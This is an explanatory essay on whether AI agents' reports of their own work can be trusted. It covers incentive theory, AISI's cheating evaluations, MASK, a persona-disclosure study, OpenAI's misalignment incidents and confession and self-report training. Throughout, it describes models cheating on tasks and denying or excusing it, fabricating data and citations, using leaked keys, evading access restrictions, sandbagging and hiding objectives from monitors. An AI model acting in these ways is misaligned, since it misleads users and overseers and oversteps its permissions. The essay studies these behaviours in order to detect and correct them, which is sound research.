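The checks that matter most for a trained model are those that affected its reward in training. A user who checks every report against the log can catch errors in the current job, but this doesn't change the model unless the company later uses the results for training. If checks during training were frequent enough to establish a habit of accurate reporting, the model can keep that habit when nobody is checking.

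Friedl and colleagues draw a similar contrast with auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But this works only because the auctioneer hands over the object. A user who asks a finished model a question usually offers it nothing for an honest answer, so training has to produce a system that answers honestly anyway.

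A system that pursues a goal of its own and can foresee consequences is different, because both the checks in training and the checks it expects from users may affect what it reports. A user who caught a false report could undo the system's work or withdraw its permissions, which would be a loss to the system if it needed either.

### When the grader makes mistakes

A check in training helps only as far as the grader gets the answer right. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and earns a reward for each call that an infallible video review confirms. The referee does best by reporting the answer that seems most likely, so rewarding accuracy also encourages honesty.

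Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger connection between honesty and accuracy. When a system is sufficiently capable and has enough information to identify the right answer, the honest ways of answering are exactly the accurate ones.

An ordinary grader is less dependable than the video review, and how much that matters depends on whether the model can learn to predict the grader's mistakes. Suppose an agent fails 1,000 jobs and can report either failure or success on each, and the grader misjudges 100 of them. If the mistakes are random, reporting failure earns the reward 90% of the time and claiming success only 10%, so the agent does better by telling the truth on every job. If all the mistakes involve a slow test that the grader never runs, then on those 100 jobs admitting failure never earns the reward and falsely claiming success always does. A capable model would learn to report failure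 on 900 jobs and success on the other 100, and the grader would judge every report correct.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a more general version of this. If the grader makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" system (one that does as well as possible under any change of conditions) gives the answer the grader would believe, even where the system's own best guess differs. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator. No existing model is robustly capable, and the proof covers settings in which an answer affects only the reward. But the theorem shows that, as a model improves, training with a predictable grader pushes it towards giving the answers the grader would believe.

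A second theorem applies even if the grader makes no mistakes in training. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and include only code that they can judge without error. The model could learn to give the correct verdict or the verdict an engineer would reach. Both policies earn full marks in training, but they give different verdicts on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineers to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not favor any one of several equally successful systems, and the grader would err somewhere outside the training conditions, the method may produce the evaluation simulator, which gives the verdict the grader would reach.

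The theorem gives no probability of failure, so it doesn't imply that training usually fails. Real training methods may favour one of the two policies for reasons that the proof leaves out, and developers may be able to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. But the theorem does rule out certainty based on behaviour alone. An honest system and an evaluation simulator would both produce a perfect record on questions that graders could settle, so such a record can't show which one a company has trained.

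For many simple matters, the user doesn't need to know whether a system is honest or an evaluation simulator. A competent grader who looks in the folder will be right about whether a file exists, so both kinds of system will report it correctly. The user does need to know when a system reports that a program has no security flaws, since even careful graders overlook flaws.

### Which reports to discount

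Incentives affect particular statements, so a user should ask of each kind who would gain if it were false and the user believed it.

| Statement | Who gains if it is false and believed | How to treat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "All tests pass." | A system rewarded for looking successful | Give it less weight |
| "I changed nothing outside this folder." | The same, or a system with a goal that needed the change | Give it less weight |
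| "Two tests still fail." | Usually nobody | Give it more weight |
| "The function is in the billing file." | Usually nobody, since the next step would fail | Treat it as before |
| "We don't store your files." | Perhaps the company | Look for outside evidence |

A user who trusted everything an agent reports less would waste checks on file names and might still check claims of success too little. In the game, when a sender and receiver have the same interests on one question, the sender can share everything it knows about that question, even if their interests conflict sharply on another.

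A sender with a strong interest in one outcome can still be informative about something else. Wolitzky describes an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two products and gains equally from selling either. A buyer learns nothing from hearing that both are excellent, but the seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, an agent that always benefits from approval might be reliable about which of its two proposed repairs is safer. Wolitzky notes that such results may not hold if the sender even slightly prefers one option, so the agent's comparison is less credible if one repair earns it more reward.

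The size of the discount should depend on where the record came from. If a user has measured how often this agent's reports of success are wrong, on similar jobs with similar stakes, the figure already includes the effect of the incentives, and discounting it again would count that effect twice. The discount is for records from other situations, such as an agent's accuracy about file locations, which doesn't show how reliably it reports a failure.

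An admission against interest deserves more weight because the system usually has an incentive not to make it. In the earlier example where the agent wrongly reported failure on 19 tasks, only 25 of its 44 admissions were true. If rewarding the agent for looking successful cut the false admissions to one, 25 of 26 would be true. Such an incentive can therefore make admissions of failure more reliable, though there may be fewer of them, even as it makes claims of success less reliable.

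Cheap-talk theory gives some support to this. Wolitzky finds it natural that a sender with an upward bias could credibly "confess" to the lowest possible value, since it has nothing to gain from being thought worse than it is. Blume and colleagues describe Morgan and Stocken's version of the game, in which the receiver doesn't know how biased the sender is, and unbiased senders can reveal sufficiently bad news exactly.

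But an admission is only as reliable as the assumption about the system's interests. If training penalised long jobs, an agent that can stop work by reporting failure might report it to avoid one. Admitting a small fault may draw attention away from a larger one, and a system trained to confess may confess to things it didn't do. An admission may also be incomplete. The report "two tests still fail" is good evidence that at least two tests fail, but weaker evidence that only two do.

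### A system that is accurate wherever it expects checks

All this relies on records of past reports, which a strategic system could make misleading. If it can tell which reports someone will check, it can be accurate in those and say whatever suits it in the rest. A thousand checked reports without an error would then be no evidence about the unchecked ones, and the system might give no other sign that anything was wrong.

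If the user randomly picks which reports to check after the agent has written them, the agent can't be accurate only in the reports that will be checked, so the results apply to unchecked reports of the same kind. They may not apply to jobs with more at stake. Suppose the user checks 20% of reports and a detected lie loses the agent nine units. If an undetected lie gains one unit, the agent does better on average by telling the truth at any checking rate above 10%, so it reports truthfully. If an undetected lie gains 81 units, the agent does better by telling the truth only when the rate is above 90%, so at 20% it does better by lying. The same agent, with the same aims, could report accurately on thousands of ordinary jobs and falsely on a job with much more at stake.

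A random audit also doesn't cover questions that nobody can settle. An auditor can confirm that the agent ran the tests, but not that it considered a simpler repair and rejected it for the reason it gave. A system that distinguished between the two kinds of question could pass every audit while giving false answers to the kind that can't be checked. A model that learned to say what graders will believe would show the same pattern, even without any plan to deceive them.

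False reports are easiest to expose on simple matters. Checking takes little effort and nearly always gives a clear answer, so the chance of detection is close to the chance that someone checks. Users who never audit anything may still discover a falsehood by accident, when a colleague tries to open a missing file or the next build fails. Logs and version histories can also expose a false report weeks later, so a strategic system would have to consider everyone who might read them in the future. One plain falsehood would also lead users to doubt the system's other statements, so the system could lose much more than it gained. For these reasons, honesty is more likely to serve a system's aims, even when those aims are bad.

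The risk of being caught can justify relying on an agent's report about whether it deleted a file, if someone checks a share of such reports and the agent can't alter the records. Logs don't deter false reports if nobody reads them, and a large enough gain can outweigh any likely penalty. Even when checks work, they justify relying on the report only because a false one would probably be discovered. They don't show that the agent is honest, so a user can't be as confident in its explanation of why it deleted the file.

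## What AI systems report when the truth counts against them

If a developer asks an agent whether it broke any rules and the agent answers "no", the developer can't tell whether it kept to the rules or broke them and didn't say so. To estimate how often agents answer "no" after breaking a rule, researchers need a set of jobs in which they know an agent broke a rule, and a record of what the agent then wrote about it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from such a set.

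### Asking models whether they cheated

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses tests of how well models can hack. AISI hides a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers, in a simulated computer system, and the model has to find it, for example by exploiting a security weakness. Each task has a limited scope and a set of rules, and AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope or takes a prohibited action as a shortcut to the goal. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a machine that wasn't the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat, and its use of the word doesn't imply that a model intended to deceive.

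Five models made 475 attempts each, and all five cheated in some of them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

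More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones. AISI thinks that how often a model cheats depends heavily on how its developer trains it.

AISI used another language model as a monitor to find cheating in so many runs. The monitor read each model's reasoning and actions, and flagged runs and individual actions that appeared to involve cheating. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cases people identified by hand to estimate how much it missed. Since the monitor may still miss some attempts, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

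AISI also asked the models about their behaviour and whether they had cheated or done anything suspicious. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Even when a model acknowledged an action that met AISI's definition of cheating, it often described the action as allowed.

We can estimate roughly how far to trust a "no" under these conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in about 60 of its 475 runs, or 12.6%. Suppose it had admitted wrongdoing in half of those 60 runs, which is slightly better than AISI found for the models in general, and had never confessed to something it hadn't done. It would then have given 445 answers without an admission, and 30 of them, about 6.7%, would have been false. A "no" would therefore lower the estimated chance of cheating from 12.6% to 6.7%, but a developer who needed to know that the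 agent had kept to the rules would still have to check the log.

The monitor's mistakes affect the measured admission rate. If the monitor flags an action that the rules permitted, a model that correctly describes the action as allowed is scored as wrong. If the monitor misses an attempt, nobody checks the model's account of it against the facts. Models may seldom mention attempts that are hard to spot in the log, and in that case the real admission rate is lower than the measured one.

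### Leaving it out, excusing it and denying it

Suppose an agent copied a solution from a website it was not allowed to use. When the developer asks what it did, the agent might describe the rest of its work and leave out the website, say that it used the website and that this was allowed, or deny using any outside website.

Only the denial is a false statement about a simple matter. The excuse combines an accurate report of an action with a mistaken judgement about a rule, and it gives the developer what they need to correct that judgement. The omission gives the developer nothing to correct, and it is worse here than in an ordinary closing message because it follows a direct question.

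AISI measured how often models named their attempted cheating and, separately, whether they described it as wrong. These measures can identify an excuse, but they are less useful for telling an omission from a denial, since a model that doesn't name its cheating may have either left it out or denied it.

Some news reports blurred these differences. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* states that most models "would not admit they had done anything wrong". Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) states that models both named their wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time, but AISI's figure covers only how often they called it wrong. A reader who took that figure as a rate of denial would conclude that models usually give false accounts of their actions, which AISI did not report.

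The difference affects how a developer should question an agent. "Did you cheat?" requires the agent to interpret a rule as well as report an action, so an agent that thinks its shortcut was permitted will answer "no". "List every outside website you used" concerns a simple matter, and the developer can compare the answer with the network log and decide whether the rules allowed each visit. The narrower question would probably get useful reports from some agents that would otherwise make excuses. It wouldn't help with an agent that omits or denies the visit, and AISI's results don't show how common those agents are.

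### Whether the models misunderstood the rules

AISI suggests that some models may have said their cheating was allowed because they misunderstood the rules. This is plausible where instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model submitted its results there. If someone had asked whether this was allowed, the model could have pointed to a real instruction in its favour.

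But the model also spent an hour finding a way around restrictions that blocked outside access. The conflicting instructions explain its choice of GitHub much better than they explain why it kept going after the software had stopped it.

In some of AISI's cases, the models' chains of thought are also evidence that they hadn't misunderstood the rules. AISI found runs in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol questioned in one run whether a step would break the rules, then took a different prohibited step. Claude Mythos Preview recognised a rule and treated its own case as an exception. If a model later claimed that it had done nothing wrong in such a run, ignorance of the rule couldn't explain the claim. But the claim could still be honest if the model really believed its case was a legitimate exception.

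In many runs the chain of thought doesn't help settle the question. Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes for each action, wrote none for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. A missing explanation is consistent with a misunderstanding, concealment, or a model taking the step without writing anything about the rules.

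To separate these possibilities better, researchers could give the rules and a description of the action to a fresh copy of the model that hadn't taken the action, and ask whether the rules allowed it. If the fresh copy also answered "yes", misunderstanding would be the likely explanation. If it usually answered "no" while the copy that had cheated answered "yes", having something to admit would appear to have changed the answer.

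An AI system may wrongly report that it broke no rules because it misunderstood them, or because it represented its action as prohibited and reported otherwise. A developer can't rely on the report in either case. Clearer rules should reduce misunderstandings but would do little about the second problem.

### Contradicting a neutral answer under pressure

MASK, the honesty benchmark that Ren and colleagues published in 2025, makes a similar comparison for facts about the world. Each of its 1,500 examples is about a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

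The researchers first give the model a prompt in which a false statement would be useful, such as a request to write a press statement for someone who would prefer different facts. They then ask it about the same proposition three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions to check for consistency. They treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. Another language model determines which answer each response gives.

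MASK counts a model's answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. It scores accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts. Under this definition, a model hasn't lied if it evades the question or has no consistent belief about it.

Among the ten models for which Ren and colleagues list exact rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. The models were less candid than these rates suggest, because no model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must therefore have evaded, refused or shown no consistent belief in at least 27%.

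Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to know more of the answers and to contradict what they knew more often. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result on 86.4% of them, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

The companies have since replaced all these models, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often a model of late 2026 would lie under the same pressure. The method remains useful, as does the finding that a model under pressure can contradict a fact it states correctly without that pressure.

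Ren and colleagues also found that models acknowledged their lies when asked afterwards, whereas the models in AISI's study admitted their shortcuts only some of the time. One possible reason is that the pressure to lie in MASK came from the prompt, so a later question could remove it, while the models in AISI's tests were being asked about shortcuts they had taken themselves.

A MASK lie also differs from a false work report in who it misleads. In many MASK examples, the person giving the instructions wants the false statement, and a model that complies misleads someone else on that person's behalf. A coding agent that wrongly reports success is misleading its own user.

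A developer could adapt the method to work reports by giving the model a log that contains two failed tests and asking it neutrally, several times, whether the tests passed. In separate runs, the model would see the same log and then write a closing message to a client who is waiting for the finished program. If the model answers the neutral question correctly but reports success to the client, it had access to the result and the pressure changed its report. If it also gets the neutral question wrong, it has a problem reading logs, and working on honesty won't fix that.

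This test needs to count omissions as well as explicit falsehoods, which are all that MASK's scoring counts. Under MASK's scoring, an agent that told the client about the 223 tests that passed but left out the two that failed would not have lied. Smyth and colleagues used a measure closer to what a developer needs, because they counted agents that failed to disclose gaps in a file review.

### Whether a model playing a professional discloses that it is an AI

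Models readily say they are AI systems, at least when nothing in their instructions conflicts with that answer. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) tested conflicting instructions on sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He told each model to be a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician. For comparison, he also ran the models with no instructions and with instructions to be a helpful AI assistant.

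In each conversation the model answered four questions about its expertise, beginning with how it had acquired its knowledge, but was never asked directly whether it was an AI. Another language model then judged whether each answer acknowledged, even indirectly, that it came from an AI. Diep collected 19,200 answers from fifty conversations for each combination of model and role.

| Role in the instructions | Answers that disclosed being an AI |
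| --- | --- |
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

The models and questions were the same in every row, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the fall. A developer who audited thousands of answers from the plain assistant would have found almost no failures, and would have been badly wrong to expect the same from the neurosurgeon persona.

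The disclosure rate in the professional roles averaged 36.2%, but individual models ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%, and larger models didn't reliably disclose more often. A model's behaviour in one role didn't predict its behaviour in another. For some models, the disclosure rate was 55 to 69 percentage points higher in the financial adviser role than in the neurosurgeon role.

Many of the answers that Diep counted as non-disclosure may be omissions, since the questions could be answered without mentioning AI. Others were false. In one conversation, the model said it had been through medical school and a six-year residency and had performed thousands of operations over 25 years. Diep calls this "credential fabrication" but doesn't say the model intended to deceive. Its instructions had told it that it was a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience. Whoever wrote those instructions would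 recognise the answer as fiction, but a patient using the finished product can't see the instructions.

In a second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon role and changed the wording around it. With no added wording, the models disclosed that they were AI in 22.7% of answers. A general instruction to "always prioritize honesty" raised this only to 26.2%, while the more specific "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. Describing the role explicitly as roleplay lowered it to 12.4%. So the models could disclose what they were without abandoning the role.

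The specific instruction raised disclosure by more than ten points in twelve of the sixteen models, but the changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 89.5. Some of the responses that still didn't disclose may have complied with the instruction, because a question about where a surgeon's knowledge comes from doesn't obviously ask about the speaker's true nature.

Diep tried only one wording for each role. The neurosurgeon's instructions stressed fame and long experience, and the financial adviser's mentioned hundreds of clients, so the gap between the two roles may have little to do with the professions. He also tested no closed commercial models. The finding that models disclose less often in a professional role than in a neutral setting is much firmer than the ranking of roles, because it held for all sixteen models.

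### Incidents that OpenAI has disclosed

In September 2026 OpenAI published its first reports under a new framework for disclosing misalignment, its term for behaviour that departs from what people intended. The reports covered six incidents, two of which involved false statements about where an answer came from.

Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes the first case, in which a model was answering routine questions about earnings in a California county. It found an exposed access key online and used it without permission, but still couldn't find the figures. It then made them up and presented them as facts from a legitimate source. TechCentral.ie adds that the model initially tried to conceal this.

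The second involved a question about lakes above a certain size. An unreleased agent found the right answer, but the task also required a citation from the web, which the agent didn't have, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. A user who checked the answer against a map would have found no mistake, because the only falsehood was the implication that someone else had published the information. Checking that an answer is right doesn't check the agent's account of how it found the answer. To do that, the user would have had to open the citation and find out who wrote the page.

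Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in development, wrote notes to itself that included instructions to hide errors from users. This is especially concerning on long jobs, where an agent may have little besides its notes on which to base its reports.

An AI system that misbehaves may still report its misconduct accurately. In its July post, OpenAI described a model that worked around a security control and explained in its comments to the user that it was doing so. Anyone who read those comments could have stopped the work.

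OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October, involving financial, medical and government data. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company classed two as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

None of this shows how often AI systems make false reports. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures, as models evade oversight* quotes OpenAI's criteria for disclosure, which favour new kinds of behaviour and failures that cast doubt on a safeguard or a published safety claim. An agent writing "all tests pass" after a failed run would be too ordinary to disclose, however often it happened. The reports also don't compare the number of incidents with the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

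OpenAI has its own interest in what becomes public. In early September it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. The acknowledgment came a day after independent researchers published a report on the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Because the disclosures embarrass the company, they are good evidence that the incidents happened, but they are much weaker evidence that there were no others.

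### How far the tests and incidents apply to ordinary work

AISI's hacking tasks probably produce more rule-breaking than most office work. The model has to attack a computer system while staying within limits, and a hard task makes a shortcut more attractive. In the most extreme case, a model working on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems and set off a security alert. A developer who plants impossible jobs to measure the miss rate may therefore also provoke conduct that ordinary failures would not.

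AI systems also cheat outside tests of hacking. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. These tasks were still tests, and OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication.

A developer can learn from AISI's results without assuming the same rate of rule-breaking. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on only 1% of ordinary jobs and admits it half the time. Its reports of no violation would be false about 0.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% in the earlier calculation. That may be good enough for accepting a routine job, but it doesn't help a security team find violations, because half of them would still go unreported.

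The miss rate might also change outside the tests. An agent may have less to lose by admitting a small shortcut to a user than by admitting that it cheated on an evaluation. But Diep's results suggest that a few lines of instructions can greatly reduce what a model discloses, and companies write such instructions for many of their products. A developer can't tell in advance which effect will be larger, so any audit should give the agent the same instructions it will have in actual use.

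Tests can also miss failures. Limited internal use of a long-running model at OpenAI revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured, and OpenAI acknowledged in July that test conditions never perfectly match actual use. It built new evaluations from those failures, which improves testing for behaviour that someone has already noticed but leaves other failures to be found in use.

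In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to read users' conversations and detect from their reactions that a model has done something wrong. OpenAI reports that this can work even when users are unaware of a problem. False reports of success are likely to be hard to catch this way, because a user who believes that all tests pass may thank the agent and close the session. The failure then appears days later, in a build with no visible connection to the conversation.

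Comparing reports with the log doesn't depend on the user's reaction. Yang and colleagues did this for a sample of real coding sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in more than a third of the work reports. Their sample is much closer to ordinary use than AISI's hacking tasks or OpenAI's incidents, but the figure isn't a miss rate, because it counts careless overstatements together with failures that an agent could see and left out.

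## Training systems to report their own failures

Training for agents often scores only their work, not their account of it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested how this affects admissions of failure. They started with a small language model that admitted about 68% of its failures on a puzzle about combining four numbers arithmetically to reach a target. They then trained it 20 separate times, each time starting from that same model, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures.

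Ten of the 20 models admitted more failures than the original and ten admitted fewer, so the training mostly made admissions unpredictable. In another set of runs, the researchers changed only how the software grouped its calculations, which would not affect the results in exact arithmetic. The models admitted between 19% and 85% of their failures. Training on a clear rule produced much steadier behaviour. When the researchers trained a model to open with "Thanks for the question" only if the prompt contained a particular marker, the models from 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

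These were small models solving short puzzles. In a model with 32 billion parameters, admissions also varied widely, but so did success on the task. Still, a developer who has measured one version's miss rate shouldn't assume that a retrained version with the same test scores has the same miss rate. A company that wants dependable admissions probably has to train for them.

### How confession training works

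OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The training has four steps:

1. The model answers a request, and the usual reward scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks the model for a "confession" about that answer. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
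3. A separate reward model, the judge, scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
4. The training applies that score only to the confession. It never changes the reward for the answer.

Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug, so it rewrites the failing test so that it passes. The agent may receive the full reward for a passing test and can then earn a second reward by admitting what it did. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to a tip line that lets wrongdoers turn themselves in and still keep the proceeds.

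The judge assesses the model's account and the evidence the model gives for it, and doesn't need an answer key that shows whether the model complied. OpenAI could therefore add confessions to ordinary training tasks instead of building special ones with known violations. But without an answer key, the judge may accept a false account.

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, somewhat improved round of training. When the model hadn't misbehaved, its confessions were already mostly right, and training changed little. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that it had broken a particular instruction and less likely to say it wasn't sure.

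On one test, the results appeared to get worse. The prompt stated that the company would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%, and some models deliberately answered questions wrongly. After training, many confessions that the judge counted as failures admitted the wrong answers but didn't explicitly give the reason. A user who only wanted to know what the model had done would have found those confessions accurate.

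### What the 4.4% measures

OpenAI reports a 4.4% chance, averaged across tests designed to induce misbehaviour, that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model had nothing to confess. The miss rate, which is the share of violations the model didn't confess, must be higher unless the model misbehaved every time.

The miss rate depends on how often the model broke instructions. If it did so in half of all cases, an overall figure of 4.4% would mean a miss rate of 8.8%. If it did so in a fifth of cases, the miss rate would be 22%, and in a tenth, 44%. OpenAI's post doesn't give the overall rate of violations, so readers can't convert the 4.4% figure into a miss rate.

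*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research by the education company DeepLearning.AI, has more detailed results. In 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour, which implies that it missed more than half in the twelfth. For five evaluations of hallucination, or made-up information, the summary gives the share of all cases with each outcome:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
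| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model hallucinated in 42.1% of cases. It hallucinated and failed to admit it in 2.9% of all cases, so it missed about 6.9% of its hallucinations. This miss rate is approximate because the four shares add up to only 95.3%. If the remaining 4.7% were all hallucinations that the model didn't admit, the miss rate would be about 16%.

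The model also confessed to hallucinating in about 21% of the cases where it hadn't. False confessions would make up a larger share of all confessions in ordinary work, where failures are rarer. Suppose an agent with these two error rates completes 1,000 tasks and fails on 50 of them. It would confess to about 47 of the failures, but also to about 196 of the successes, so only 19% of its confessions would be true.

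These confessions would still help a developer decide what to check. Checking only the 243 tasks with a confession would find nearly all the failures with about a quarter of the work of checking everything. Only about three of the 757 tasks without a confession would be failures. The example depends on error rates from tests of hallucination carrying over to reports about work, which a developer would have to verify with a random audit.

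### Why a model might confess to a judge it could fool

Barak and colleagues argue that a model can earn more reward by confessing honestly, even if it might fool the judge of its confessions as well as the judge of its answers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing the tests on a hard programming task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on the task. A confession that falsely denies the cheating might also succeed half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, the honest confession earns more reward.

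OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had 12 words, and the judge caught fewer of the violations as training went on. The same judge graded the confessions, but these became more accurate, until they reported nearly all the violations. The judge couldn't reliably find the faulty sentences itself, but it could check a sentence once the confession pointed to it.

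The experiment supports the assumption when the misconduct is easy to demonstrate. Confession training may not account for all of the improvement, because a model may also get better at recognising a trick as it learns to use it. A control run with the same faulty reward but no confession training would show how much that training contributed.

The assumption is weaker for faults that are hard to explain. Suppose an agent has subtly distorted a measurement. If it explains this fully, the judge understands and accepts the confession 90% of the time. If it mentions only a trivial formatting mistake, the judge overlooks the omission and accepts the confession 98% of the time. Training would then favour the confession that is true but incomplete.

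A company could add a bonus for true admissions of serious faults. In this example, a bonus of about 9% of the ordinary reward would be enough for the full confession to earn more reward. But if the judge understood the explanation only 20% of the time, the bonus would have to be almost four times the ordinary reward. A more capable judge would also help, as would training tasks in which developers had planted subtle faults that they could recognise in a confession.

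### Agents that report misconduct as it happens

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* on OpenAI's alignment blog, trained agents to report misconduct during the work without being asked, whereas a confession is requested afterward. They used 45 artificial environments in which the agent had instructions to pursue a hidden side task while doing a user's job. They inserted a call to a reporting tool beside each action that served the side task, then fine-tuned the models on the resulting records, with about 400 pairs of examples per model.

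They then tested the agents in 15 new environments covering programming, system administration and simulated office work. Their main measure was the rate of "undetected successful attacks", the share of runs in which the agent completed the hidden task without being detected.

| Model | Before training | After training | Estimated miss rate for successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% | 11% |
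| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% | 22% |

The last column divides the second figure by the first. This calculation assumes that nothing detected the attacks before training and that training didn't change how often they succeeded. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 still carried out the attacks after training, so the improvement came mostly from reporting them. The agents made almost no false reports on harmless runs, a much better result than in OpenAI's hallucination tests, where models made false confessions.

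Self-reports also revealed attacks that an outside monitor missed. The monitor was GPT-4.1, set to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless runs, and it missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported. It did worse when each action looked normal by itself, such as choosing a more expensive flight. It did as well as or better than the self-reports when a single action was obviously suspicious.

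For comparison, the researchers trained a model to ignore the hidden task. This also reduced undetected attacks, but the model's compliance with harmless system instructions fell from 97% to 4%. Training the agent to report left its other behaviour much closer to normal.

In all these tests, the agent had instructions to misbehave. Lee and colleagues also tried a scenario without such instructions. An agent managing a company's email discovers that an executive wants to replace it, and the agent has a chance to act against him. Agents trained to report instructed misconduct also reported some of this uninstructed misconduct, and got better at reporting it with more training examples.

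When the researchers used another model to search for prompts that would defeat the self-reporting, prompts that described the hidden task as routine compliance work reduced the number of reports. An agent might not report something that its instructions present as legitimate. The prompts that defeated the self-reports mostly didn't defeat the monitor, and using both let the fewest attacks through.

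### From small mistakes to hidden objectives

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used much simpler training data. They wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a correct and a false answer, which made 770 short dialogues. In each dialogue, the assistant gives one of the answers, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies truthfully. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so it learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

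They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, such as booking only one airline's flights even when these were far more expensive, and instructed it to keep the objective secret. When asked directly, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model admitted it almost every time, and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of the runs without a hidden objective. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original.

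Getting the model to describe the objective was harder. The fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. On three of the four tasks, the results didn't change when the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story to use. The model pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before, so the training affected only what it said when questioned.

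Li and colleagues tested which part of the training produced these admissions. When they trained the model only on the second reply, with the mistake already in the text, it no longer revealed any details on any task. The training worked well only when the model had learned to produce the false answers itself.

The experiments also used hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to call that answer false mostly removed the benefit, while training it to call the answer true, as it apparently believed, restored much of it. So the benefit depended more on the model reporting what it believed than on its reports being correct.

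After the training, the model also followed system instructions less often when they conflicted with a user's, in 61% of cases instead of 72%. The order to keep the objective secret was itself a system instruction, so some of the admissions may reflect weaker obedience instead of greater honesty. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main cause, but they recommend tests in which an honest answer doesn't require the model to break an instruction.

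### Which techniques elicit the truth

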